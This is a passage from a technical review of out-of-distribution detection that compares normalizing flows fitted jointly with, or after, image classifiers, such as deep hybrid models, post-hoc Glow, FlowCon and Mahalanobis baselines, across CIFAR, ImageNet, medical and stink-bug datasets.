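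But the AUTC also depends on the scale of the score. Replacing a confidence p with −log(1 − p) keeps the images in the same order, so a user could make the same decisions with a converted threshold, but it would spread out the confidences crowded near 1 and change the AUTC. The comparison above is between a log density and an ordinary probability, so some of the density's advantage may come from the logarithm.

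Schlumbom also measures separation by subtracting the average share of OOD images above the threshold from the average share of ID images above it, which equals 1 − 2 · AUTC. His softmax value of 0.137 agrees with the table, but he gets 0.337 for the density, while the table implies 0.264. He may have rescaled the densities over a different range, which would be enough to change the result.

When the threshold is set so that the error rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are equal, the density misclassifies 16% of the images in each group and softmax misclassifies 17%, a tiny improvement for the density. The density is more useful for picking out images that are almost certainly familiar. With the threshold at 96% of its range, 18% of the CIFAR-10 images pass and no CIFAR-100 images do.

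### Stink bugs

Many CIFAR-100 images show things like apples, clocks or lamps, which are hard to confuse with animals or vehicles. Schlumbom also built a test in which all the near-OOD images show close relatives of the training classes. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries is concerned about the brown marmorated stink bug, an agricultural pest that has spread to Europe and North America. Ideally, a classifier trained on the stink bugs already found in New Zealand would recognise this pest as something new.

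The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload pictures of organisms they encounter. New Zealand had just six photographs of the brown marmorated stink bug, all from one observation, so Schlumbom used records from the whole world:

| Species | Role | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Brown shield bug | ID | 754 |
| Pittosporum shield bug | ID | 1,935 |
| Brown soldier bug | ID | 2,173 |
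| Green vegetable bug | ID | 14,550 |
| Brown marmorated stink bug | OOD | 10,000 |
| Yellow spotted stink bug | OOD | 5,856 |

He trained on 80% of the ID photographs, reduced to 32 or 64 pixels along the shorter side. The classes are very unequal in size. Always predicting "green vegetable bug" would give 75% accuracy on the full dataset, so he also tried limiting the number of photographs per species.

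The AUROC on the two pest species was 0.603, so a randomly chosen pest got a higher density than a randomly chosen familiar bug about 40% of the time. That is far too often for a system meant to detect an invasion. The true AUROC could be lower, because one iNaturalist observation can contain several photographs of the same animal. If some of these ended up in the training set and others in the test set, the ID test images would resemble the training images more closely than photographs of new animals would.

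An obvious reason for the low score is that the species look alike, and the small images probably hide some of the markings that distinguish them. But the same model also had an AUROC of only 0.753 on CIFAR-100, whose images mostly don't show insects, so its features may be less informative about unfamiliar images. It was trained on fewer photographs than the CIFAR-10 model, and separating four kinds of bug may not require features that respond to furniture or trees.

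### Accuracy and speed

On the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, the reproduced model's density detects out-of-distribution inputs better than its softmax confidence, with little loss of accuracy and little added time.

Cao and Zhang report small gains in accuracy over the plain classifier: 96.3% against 96.0% on CIFAR-10, 81.3% against 80.5% on CIFAR-100 and 97.5% against 97.1% on CLINC150. It is hard to tell whether these gains are real. The paper gives a margin of ±0.01 for the CIFAR-10 accuracies. If that is in percentage points, it equals one image out of 10,000. Separately trained networks normally differ by more than that, so the ± may mean something else.

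Schlumbom did not reproduce the gain. His best detector has an accuracy of 95.06%, about a percentage point below the 96% that Wide ResNet-28-10 can reach on its own. Detection depends on dividing each feature vector by its largest entry, but this step may explain more of the gap than the density loss does, because accuracy was about 0.6 points higher without it. The density loss is probably not the main reason, since accuracy barely changed with λ while λ stayed below the collapse threshold.

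A single forward pass produces both the label and the density. Cao and Zhang measured 0.84 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.62 for the plain classifier and 6.33 for the ensemble of ten networks. This makes the model an attractive substitute for an ensemble when computing time is limited. SNGP is just as fast, at 0.82 milliseconds, and has no density weight to tune.

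## Fitting the flow after the classifier is trained

A user who already has a good classifier can freeze it and fit only the flow. This post-hoc approach keeps the classifier's accuracy and prevents the density loss from collapsing the features, but it also means the flow's training can't improve them.

### The procedure

Cook and colleagues use a simple version with four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and pass the training images through it, with the same random augmentation as in its own training.
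2. Take the features h that enter the last linear layer and divide each vector by its Euclidean length.
3. Train a flow to maximise the average log density of these vectors. The labels play no part.
4. Set a threshold from the log densities of held-out ID images, and flag every test image below it.

The last step sets the threshold on held-out images because a flow gives its own training images higher densities than new ones. A threshold set on the training images would reject too many familiar inputs.

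The division in step 2 separates two kinds of information. Apart from a constant, the logits are

Wᵀh = ‖h‖ · Wᵀ(h/‖h‖)

where W holds the weights of the linear layer. The direction h/‖h‖ determines which class fits best, and the length ‖h‖ scales all the logits and so mostly affects confidence. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Without this step, a perfect picture of a cat can get a low density merely because its feature vector is unusually long. Cook's group found that the division raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 model from 0.856 to 0.965 on SVHN and from 0.577 to 0.859 on CIFAR-100. With an ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC on iNaturalist photographs from chance level to 0.818. With Swin-T, a transformer, it helped on two OOD datasets and slightly hurt on the other two.

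The flow is a Glow model with ten blocks of two linear layers each. For the 512 features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden layers have 2,048 units. The flow then has roughly 20 million weights, more than the classifier, but it still runs quickly because it uses each weight only once per image, while a convolution reuses its weights at every position. Training uses Adam and lasts one epoch, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 for ImageNet, whereas tuning the joint model took 4,800 epochs of training the whole network.

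### Strong on textures, weak on scenes

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the flow reached an AUROC of 0.994 on random noise and 0.961 on SVHN, compared with 0.909 and 0.886 for softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, the flow and softmax confidence both reached 0.859, while the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of e^(f_k) over all classes) reached 0.884.

The ImageNet results are more uneven. ReAct, the strongest competitor, clips unusually large features before it computes the energy score:

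| Classifier | Score | Textures | iNaturalist | SUN | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.816 | 0.805 |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 0.904 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.919 |
| ResNet-50 | Flow | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.725 |
| Swin-T | Softmax | 0.817 | 0.899 | 0.813 | 0.803 |
| Swin-T | ReAct | 0.855 | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.793 |
| Swin-T | Flow | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

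The paper's headline result is 0.982 on Textures, a set of close-up surface patterns. But on the same ResNet-50, the flow does worse than plain softmax on the other three datasets, which show plants, animals and scenes. A user who expects unfamiliar objects or places would be better off with ReAct.

The choice of classifier changes the flow's result on iNaturalist by ten points, so Cook's group fitted flows to 80 pretrained ImageNet classifiers to see which features suit the method. The flows detected Textures better when features of the same class pointed in similar directions (correlation 0.72) and worse when the features as a whole spread widely over the sphere (−0.68). Classifiers with more widely spread features tended to be more accurate (0.50), but how tightly each class clustered had no clear relation to accuracy. The detection results are only correlations, and they cover a single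 far-OOD dataset.

The type of flow mattered less. RealNVP, Glow and a residual flow scored 0.921, 0.970 and 0.969 on SVHN, and 0.863, 0.859 and 0.803 on CIFAR-100. Deep hybrid models use residual flows, which are often the best density estimators of the three, but the residual flow scored lowest on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test.

### How long to train the flow

Training the flow for longer made the detector worse. In one run on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.961 after the first epoch and 0.844 after a thousand. The log density of OOD images rose along with that of ID images, and detection peaked long before the loss on held-out ID images began to rise. Early stopping based on that loss would therefore stop too late.

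The division in step 2 may contribute to this. It puts all the features on a sphere, where the density has no upper limit, just as on the cube in Schlumbom's model. The flow can keep raising the density by stretching the direction that points away from the origin, which raises it for familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

Training for a fixed single epoch avoids having to decide when to stop, but the choice of one epoch isn't entirely independent of OOD data, because Cook's group saw the early peak in AUROC on SVHN, one of their test sets. In a medical study, however, a flow improved up to its hundredth epoch, and *FlowCon* trains for 700. A single epoch is therefore a reasonable default for this recipe but not a general rule.

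### Starting from a Gaussian

The classic post-hoc density model is much simpler than a flow. A detector published by Kimin Lee and colleagues in 2018 fits one Gaussian to the features of each class, with a mean μ_c per class and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Its score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

max over c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The distance measures deviations relative to how much the training features vary. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

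Zisselman and Tamar (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, show that a linear flow, h = Az + b, is the same model as a Gaussian fitted to the features. Maximum likelihood sets b to the mean of the features and AAᵀ to their covariance. They start from this flow and add ten coupling layers whose networks initially output zero, so that each added layer begins as the identity. The detector therefore starts out as good as the Gaussian, and training then moves the density away from that Gaussian. An ordinary coupling flow trained on the same features started with a low AUROC, which rose erratically. The name "residual flow" refers to the correction of a Gaussian, not to the invertible residual blocks used in other residual flows.

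The method fits a separate flow for every class and layer, which becomes impractical with many classes. It also nudges each test image slightly in the direction that raises its density, which tends to help familiar images more. A logistic regression then weights the layers' scores. The size of the nudge and the layer weights need tuning, either on real OOD images or on adversarial ones, which are ID images altered to fool the classifier. The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

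| OOD data | Gaussian, adversarial tuning | Flow, adversarial tuning | Gaussian, OOD tuning | Flow, OOD tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.769 | 0.901 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.662 | 0.872 | 0.982 | 0.990 |

Without OOD data for tuning, the flow is far better than the Gaussian on two of the datasets. But tuning on real OOD images raises the Gaussian's AUROC on LSUN from 0.662 to 0.982, a larger gain than switching to the flow gives, and leaves the flow with almost no advantage. The nudge also accounts for part of the flow's results. Without it, the adversarially tuned flow scored 0.907 on SVHN, below the Gaussian, which uses a similar nudge.

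Zisselman and Tamar did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. *FlowCon* reran their method on this pair with a ResNet-18 and reports scores of 0.764 for their method, 0.639 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.865 for softmax confidence. Both density methods did well on far-OOD data in the same tests, so they apparently respond much more to differences in image style than to unfamiliar classes.

### Labels and earlier layers

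*FlowCon* fits a single RealNVP flow for all classes to the frozen features. The flow learns a Gaussian in its output space for each training image, instead of using one standard Gaussian for all of them. Images i and j count as similar if both have a high density under the Gaussian of image i. The contrastive loss increases this similarity for images of the same class and reduces it for images of different classes, while the usual density loss keeps each image close to its own Gaussian. After training, the method averages the Gaussians of each class into one and scores a test image by its highest density under any of these class Gaussians.

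This score omits the log-determinant, so it isn't the density of the features. It works well all the same on a ResNet-18, and less well on a small Wide ResNet:

| Training data / OOD data | ResNet-18, softmax | ResNet-18, contrastive flow | Wide ResNet, softmax | Wide ResNet, contrastive flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / six far-OOD sets | 0.907 | 0.972 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.940 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
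| CIFAR-100 / six far-OOD sets | 0.793 | 0.882 | 0.653 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.828 | 0.729 | 0.670 |

The paper attributes the difference partly to the number of features, which is 512 for the ResNet and 128 for the Wide ResNet. The Wide ResNet results also vary oddly with the density weight λ. With CIFAR-100 as training data, the AUROC on the far-OOD sets was 0.756 at λ = 0.05, 0.836 at the chosen 0.07 and 0.758 at 0.3. An eight-point gain from raising λ by only 0.02 looks more like luck than a real optimum, so the 0.836 is probably too high.

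A post-hoc method can also use features from earlier layers, which may contain information that the last layer has discarded. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows* (Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues, 2025) averages the output of each of the five stages of a ResNet-18, joins the results into one vector, normalizes it and fits a RealNVP with four coupling layers. Hospitals have a practical reason to prefer post-hoc methods, which don't change the classifier, because a regulator may have approved it as it is.

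Their first classifier recognises eleven organs in small CT images taken in one plane. With eight other medical image sets as out-of-distribution data, the flow had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.881 for ViM, the best of ten competing post-hoc methods. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the directions in which the training features vary most. The flow perfectly separated images of tissue slides, skin, retinas and blood cells. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.782 and 0.858, for CT images of the same organs taken in the other two planes.

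The second classifier grades brain tumours from MRI scans and had only 274 training scans. The overall AUROC was 0.846, compared with 0.809 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.466 for softmax. The average hides large differences between the kinds of OOD scan:

| Change in the test scans | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other organ | 1.000 |
| Other type of scan | 0.944 |
| Image artefacts and processing errors | 0.910 |
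| Other patient population | 0.703 |
| Other diagnosis | 0.684 |

The detector is weakest on unfamiliar diseases and patient groups, where a wrong prediction would be hard for a person to notice.

Lotfi and colleagues describe the training as free of OOD data, but they kept the version of the flow with the best AUROC on a validation set, which contained breast ultrasound images for the first model and a different type of MRI scan for the second. The flow did best with features from all five stages of the network, whereas ViM and ReAct use only the end of it, so part of the flow's lead probably comes from the extra features. For unfamiliar diagnoses and populations, however, the flow worked better with the last two stages alone.

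The same approach works on networks other than classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision*, Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues (2023) fitted a flow to features of an object detector on the COCO photographs and used the density to adjust a robot's camera. Across 13 laboratory scenes, choosing the camera settings with the highest density raised the detector's average precision by about four percentage points, though it fell by 29 points in one scene. The paper includes histograms in which random noise gets clearly lower densities than photographs, but it reports no AUROC.

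### Cheaper scores on the same features

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) tested how much a powerful density model adds. They fitted a diffusion model to the frozen features of trained ResNet-18 classifiers from OpenOOD, a public benchmark with fixed models and datasets. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step. Its steps can run as a deterministic, invertible process, which makes it a continuous normalizing flow and gives it a log density with a volume term. It differs from coupling flows like Glow, so the results apply to them only roughly.

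The table compares it with simpler scores on the same networks. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to a close training example in feature space. Relative Mahalanobis takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| AUROC, near-OOD / far-OOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
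|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature | 0.881 / 0.910 | 0.809 / 0.787 | 0.837 / 0.908 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 |
| ViM | 0.887 / 0.935 | 0.750 / 0.817 | 0.787 / 0.913 |
| Diffusion model, full density | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Diffusion model, no volume term | 0.894 / 0.925 | 0.759 / 0.781 | 0.591 / 0.711 |
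| Single Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.629 / 0.648 | 0.636 / 0.751 | 0.649 / 0.658 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the diffusion model clearly beats the plain Gaussian and the mixture, so a more flexible density helps. But relative Mahalanobis, which is also built from Gaussians, does better still. It uses the class labels and amounts to a density ratio. The Gaussian for all the data serves as the background distribution, which Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies is needed. On ImageNet-200, the full density performs close to chance on near-OOD data. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

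Leaving out the volume term often improves the result, as in *FlowCon*. The exact density is usually the worse score here, even though exact densities are the usual reason to choose a flow over other models.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method by Mukhoti and colleagues, also models features with a mixture of Gaussians. But it fits one Gaussian per class and trains the classifier with spectral normalization, which these ResNets lack, so the mixture's poor results are not a fair test of it.

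Training the diffusion model took about 200 minutes on a data-centre GPU for each CIFAR dataset and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200. Fitting the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor, and fitting the mixture took at most 7.5 minutes. A flow trained for one epoch takes much less compute to train than the diffusion model, but on CIFAR-100 images Cook's flow did no better than softmax.

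A flow could still be useful where storage is limited, because its size does not depend on the number of training images. The nearest-neighbour score requires storing the training features, which take up about 100 megabytes for CIFAR-10 with 512 features per image, but over 10 gigabytes for ImageNet's 1.28 million images with 2,048 features each. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, these results give little reason to fit a flow before trying nearest neighbours or relative Mahalanobis.

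### Joint and post-hoc training compared

AUROCs from different papers are hard to compare because the classifiers differ. Measuring each method's gain over the softmax confidence of a comparable network partly corrects for this. The next table shows these gains for models trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. The softmax figures for the last two rows use a temperature.

| Detector | Encoder | Softmax | Detector's AUROC | Gain |
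|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt deep hybrid model (joint) | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.042 |
| Glow, one epoch | ResNet-18 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.001 |
| Contrastive flow | ResNet-18 | 0.865 | 0.940 | 0.075 |
| Contrastive flow | Wide ResNet-40-2 | 0.865 | 0.852 | −0.012 |
| Diffusion model, no volume term | ResNet-18 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.014 |
| Nearest neighbours | ResNet-18 | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.026 |

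The joint model gains more than most of the post-hoc detectors but less than one post-hoc flow. But Schlumbom tuned the joint model on CIFAR-100, and its softmax score comes from a network that the density loss had already changed.

A fair comparison of joint and sequential training uses the same encoder and density model for both and reports a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. For images, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) come closest in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They studied NatPN, which uses a flow to determine how much evidence supports a prediction, and DUE, which uses a Gaussian process instead. Both methods start from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Sequential training then freezes the encoder and trains only the flow or Gaussian process, while joint training continues to update the encoder as well. Over five OOD datasets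 and five random seeds, joint training was better on most measures, and they recommend it.

The abstract attributes better results to "decoupling" the encoder and the uncertainty head, which means giving them separate learning rates while still training them jointly. In the default CIFAR settings for NatPN, the encoder's learning rate is 500 times lower than the flow's, and the joint phase lasts only 20 epochs after 200 epochs of ordinary training. The best-performing version is therefore closer to lightly fine-tuning a trained classifier than to training a deep hybrid model from scratch.

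A separate test with a larger network, ResNet-50, varied what the encoder learned before the joint phase:

| NatPN's encoder before joint training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.5% | 0.858 |
| Trained on CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 0.769 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 84.2% | 0.891 |

The first two rows support letting the flow shape the features from the start. But DUE had lower accuracy and slightly worse detection when its encoder started untrained. Starting from ImageNet features helped both methods, and getting those features requires no joint training.

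These results support joint training in general more than the deep hybrid model in particular, because NatPN has no separate density loss and so lacks the term that rewards shrinking the features. The joint encoder also trained for longer than the frozen one, and none of the OOD sets was CIFAR-10, the usual near-OOD test for CIFAR-100.

Two earlier comparisons favoured joint training, but PostNet's used a small tabular dataset and OpenHybrid's reported only a threshold-dependent F-score. The other papers do not compare joint training with fitting the flow afterwards. Cao and Zhang removed the flow or the spectral normalization but never froze the encoder, and Cook's group, Zisselman and Tamar, *FlowCon*, Lotfi's group and Järve's group trained no joint models.

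The practical differences are clearer than the difference in detection:

| | Joint training | Flow on a frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The whole classifier | None; only the flow trains |
| Accuracy | Can fall; about one point lower in the rebuilt deep hybrid model | Unchanged |
| Main settings | Density weight, spectral bound, optimizers, preprocessing | Layer, preprocessing, length of flow training |
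| Feature collapse | Either loss can cause it | Only the classifier's own training can cause it |
| Features | The flow can change them | Fixed, apart from the choice of network and layers |

The last row gives the best argument for joint training, because no density model can recover information that a frozen encoder has discarded. Joint training might preserve that information, although neither loss directly rewards doing so.

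A designer can also try to preserve such information while training the classifier. Charpentier and colleagues tested two ways to do this, bi-Lipschitz constraints and a reconstruction loss. The constraints reduced feature collapse in toy examples and improved detection on simple tasks, but they did not significantly improve detection on CIFAR-100, and they made the models less accurate on shifted versions of the training data. The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to spurious correlations that features irrelevant to the classes can introduce. The reconstruction loss did not prevent feature collapse at all.

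For the deep hybrid model, one could train Wide ResNet-28-10 twice with the same flow, blocking the flow's gradient at h in one of the runs, and compare the AUROCs on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This would largely settle whether joint training improves the model's out-of-distribution detection.

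## Larger images, more classes and larger networks

Researchers have mostly trained classifiers and flows together on small images. Zhang and colleagues used at most 100 image classes with their OpenHybrid model, as did Cao and Zhang with theirs. Lee and colleagues used digits and CIFAR-10. Schlumbom's largest photographs were 64 pixels along the shorter side. A brief search found no deep hybrid model trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, although one may exist.

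Cook and colleagues write that having to learn the feature space at the same time as the flow limits joint training, but they do not test this. The possible obstacles are training time, the number of features, the number of classes and the need to change weights that a user may want to keep.

Larger images alone need not be a problem for the flow in a deep hybrid model, because the length of the feature vector depends on the network, not the image. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, outputs 2,048 averaged features at any resolution. A flow applied directly to pixels, by contrast, has to handle 3,072 values for a CIFAR image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image.

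### Training time

Cao and Zhang measured the training time in milliseconds per example:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC150 (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 1.39 | 1.40 | 3.66 |
| Spectral normalization only | 1.58 | 1.60 | 3.71 |
| Flow only | 2.25 | 2.31 | 3.98 |
| Deep hybrid model | 2.43 | 2.54 | 4.01 |

The deep hybrid model takes about 1.75 times as long as the plain classifier on CIFAR-10 and 1.81 times as long on CIFAR-100. On the text data, where the classifier is the language model XLNet, it takes 1.10 times as long. On CIFAR-10, the flow alone adds 0.86 milliseconds and spectral normalization alone adds 0.19, although Cao and Zhang write that spectral normalization causes most of the extra work.

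The flow takes up a surprisingly large share of the running time for how little it computes. One pass through a flow with 12.3 million weights takes about 12 million multiplications per image, while Wide ResNet-28-10 takes about 5.2 billion, based on a count of its layers. The flow is probably slow because it runs many small steps in sequence, including repeated passes to estimate the log-determinant, and a graphics processor (GPU) handles such steps inefficiently. If so, larger batches would reduce the time per image, and the slowdown need not get worse with a larger classifier.

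Searching for the density weight λ takes much longer than the slowdown of a single run suggests, because each new λ changes how the encoder learns and the user has to train the whole network again. The search budgeted earlier takes as long as about 10.5 plain training runs with the spectral bound fixed, or about 42 if the user also searches over four spectral bounds.

A rough conversion to ImageNet is possible. ResNet-50 needs 4.07 billion multiplications for a 224 × 224 image, slightly fewer than Wide ResNet-28-10 needs for a CIFAR image. If training time scales with this number, a training image takes about 1.1 milliseconds on Cao and Zhang's hardware. A common training length of 90 epochs then takes

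1,280,000 · 90 · 1.1 ms ≈ 35 hours

The smaller search would take about 15 days and the larger one about 61 days. These estimates exclude image loading time and depend on the slowdown staying at 1.75, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

A university group can still run such a search. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues trained eight versions of an invertible network on ImageNet, using six GPUs. Each version needs 9.08 billion multiplications per image, over twice as many as ResNet-50, so the eight runs took roughly as much arithmetic as training ResNet-50 18 times.

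A user can also shorten the search for λ by training an ordinary classifier once and starting every joint run from it. If the joint phase needed to be only a tenth as long as the ordinary training, as in Charpentier and colleagues' NatPN experiments, trying ten values of λ on ImageNet would take less compute in total than three ordinary training runs. However, a short joint phase also gives the flow less time to shape the features.

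### The number of features

The density loss is summed over features, so it grows with their number. For independent features with a standard deviation of 1, a perfectly fitted flow has a loss of 1.42 nats per feature, or 908 nats for 640 features and 2,906 for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50. Shrinking the features by a given factor also lowers the loss 3.2 times as much with 2,048 features as with 640, so a λ that works with 640 may cause a collapse with 2,048. If only the product of λ and the number of features mattered, Schlumbom's collapse threshold on CIFAR-10 would fall from 0.0036 to 0.0011.

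Dividing the density loss by the number of features, as OpenHybrid does, would correct for this. But λ also depends on other things, which can have a much larger effect. Schlumbom's threshold was roughly three times higher on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100, although both models had 640 features. Cao and Zhang's λ for images is 10,000 times their λ for text, while XLNet's feature vectors have at most 1,024 entries. None of these experiments varies only the number of features, so the effect of that number on the collapse threshold is inferred from the formula.

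Random noise in the log-determinant is another possible problem with many features. A residual flow estimates the trace of a matrix J by drawing a random vector v and computing vᵀJv. Suppose J is half the identity matrix and the entries of v come from a standard Gaussian. One estimate then has the following mean and standard deviation:

| Number of features | Mean (true trace) | Standard deviation | Relative error |
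|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 320 | 18 | 5.6% |
| 2,048 | 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% |

The noise grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the trace. It may do little harm in training, which averages it over many images and steps. At test time, however, the detector compares each image's score with a threshold, and an error of 18 nats would be far larger than the 3.7-nat interquartile range of Schlumbom's CIFAR-10 scores.

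His flow probably had much less noise than this example, because it hardly rescaled the features. Cao and Zhang do not report how large the noise is, but a user can measure it by scoring the same image many times. Averaging those scores reduces the noise, and replacing the residual flow with coupling layers removes it. Cook and colleagues also note that residual flows train more slowly than the alternatives.

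### The number of classes

The flow in a deep hybrid model maps all features to a single Gaussian, while a good classifier tends to place each class in its own cluster. Because the flow is continuous and invertible, it can't cut the Gaussian into separate pieces. It can only make the density between the clusters very low, and must do so for many more gaps when there are 100 classes instead of 10. If the density in a gap is too high, an OOD image whose features fall there will be mistaken for in-distribution.

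Schlumbom's experiments give some support to this argument. The next table compares the AUROC of the flow's density with that of the highest softmax probability from the same network:

| ID data (classes) | OOD data | Density | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | SVHN | 0.974 | 0.947 |
| SVHN (10) | CIFAR-10 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| SVHN (10) | CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
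| CIFAR-100 (100) | CIFAR-10 | 0.707 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | SVHN | 0.623 | 0.801 |
| Stink bugs (4) | Pest species | 0.603 | 0.760 |
| Stink bugs (4) | CIFAR-100 | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Stink bugs (4) | SVHN | 0.904 | 0.829 |

On CIFAR-100, the flow's density is a much worse out-of-distribution detector than the softmax score the classifier already provides. The classifier itself still reaches 80.65% accuracy, which is typical for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on this dataset.

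The features also contained useful information about OOD images. When Schlumbom plotted them in two dimensions, the SVHN images were clearly separated from the CIFAR-100 images, and the CIFAR-10 images less so. He concludes that the encoder had not collapsed and that the flow failed to model the features. The softmax result supports this, since the linear layer uses the same features and separates SVHN much better than the flow does. Longer training seemed unlikely to help because the AUROCs had stopped rising, but he does not rule it out.

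Schlumbom suspects that 100 small clusters are harder to model than 10 large ones, especially with few images per class, but says the exact reason is unclear. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so his comparison changes both the number of classes and the number of images per class. Because 500 points span at most 499 dimensions, the training images for a CIFAR-100 class can't show how it varies in every direction of the 640-dimensional feature space. Training on CIFAR-10 with only 500 images per class would separate the effect of having more classes from that of having fewer images per class.

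The number of classes can't be the whole explanation. The stink bug dataset has only four classes, and the density again did much worse than softmax on the near-OOD data, scoring 0.603 against 0.760. Schlumbom takes this as a sign that the flow could model those features better too.

The flow's training may also be at fault, since the usable range of λ on CIFAR-100 was narrow. Turning off weight decay for the flow alone might let it learn at a lower λ and widen that range, but Schlumbom does not report trying this.

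Other joint models have done better with many classes. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, OpenHybrid achieved an AUROC of 0.856, compared with Schlumbom's 0.707, although both use a single Gaussian. Cao and Zhang's version without spectral normalization scored even higher, but that result is weaker evidence because Schlumbom could not reproduce their paper's perfect scores.

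Giving each class its own flow avoids the single Gaussian, but the number of flows then grows with the number of classes. *FlowCon* points out that Zisselman and Tamar's post-hoc method needs 400 flows for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, one for each of the 100 classes at each of four layers. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same network would need 4,000. A deep hybrid model avoids this problem because it has one flow regardless of the number of classes.

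### Pretrained networks

Many users start from a network that someone else trained on a large dataset, and joint training changes its weights. People routinely fine-tune pretrained networks, so *FlowCon* goes too far in calling retraining the classifier unsuitable for real-world use in general. The objection does hold when other systems depend on the same features or when the user lacks the resources to validate the classifier again.

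Spectral normalization can make the change abrupt. If a pretrained layer stretches some vectors by a factor of 12 and the bound is 3, the first training step divides all the layer's weights by four before the rest of the network can adapt. A higher bound avoids this, but a bound that no layer exceeds has no effect.

Two experiments show that joint training can start from a pretrained network. Charpentier and colleagues' NatPN detected OOD images best when its encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, and Cao and Zhang fine-tuned XLNet together with a flow. However, the flow can hardly have influenced XLNet. For 768 features with a standard deviation of 1, the density loss is about 1,090 nats, and Cao and Zhang's λ of 0.000006 reduces it to 0.007, compared with a classification loss of 0.152 on the test data. XLNet therefore learned almost entirely from the labels during fine-tuning, and a flow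 fitted afterwards might have done as well.

### An invertible classifier on ImageNet

The best evidence that joint training can scale to ImageNet comes from the older design, in which the flow itself is the encoder. Mackowiak and colleagues trained such a flow on ImageNet with the information-bottleneck loss that Ardizzone and colleagues had developed on CIFAR, using one Gaussian for each of the 1,000 classes. The network classifies an image by comparing the output z with the centres of these Gaussians.

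The network follows the layout of ResNet-50 where possible and replaces its non-invertible parts. For example, a discrete cosine transform replaces the final averaging over the image. An ordinary network would keep only the average of each 7 × 7 feature map, while the transform also computes 48 further values that describe how the feature varies across the image.

Learning a cluster centre with 150,528 coordinates for each of 1,000 classes would take about 150 million parameters, compared with 55 million in the rest of the network. The group instead learned the 3,072 averaged coordinates freely and built the others as weighted sums of 128 shared vectors, which reduced the total for the centres to about 22 million parameters. They also had to soften the training labels slightly, because with hard labels the loss keeps pushing the centres further apart.

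The loss is the density loss plus β times the classification loss. The group's density loss is an average over dimensions, so β = 1 appears to correspond to a density weight of 1/D, where D is the number of pixel values. The OOD score flags unusually high and unusually low densities, and the OOD images are ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog:

| β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Mean AUROC, corrupted images |
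|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density only) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
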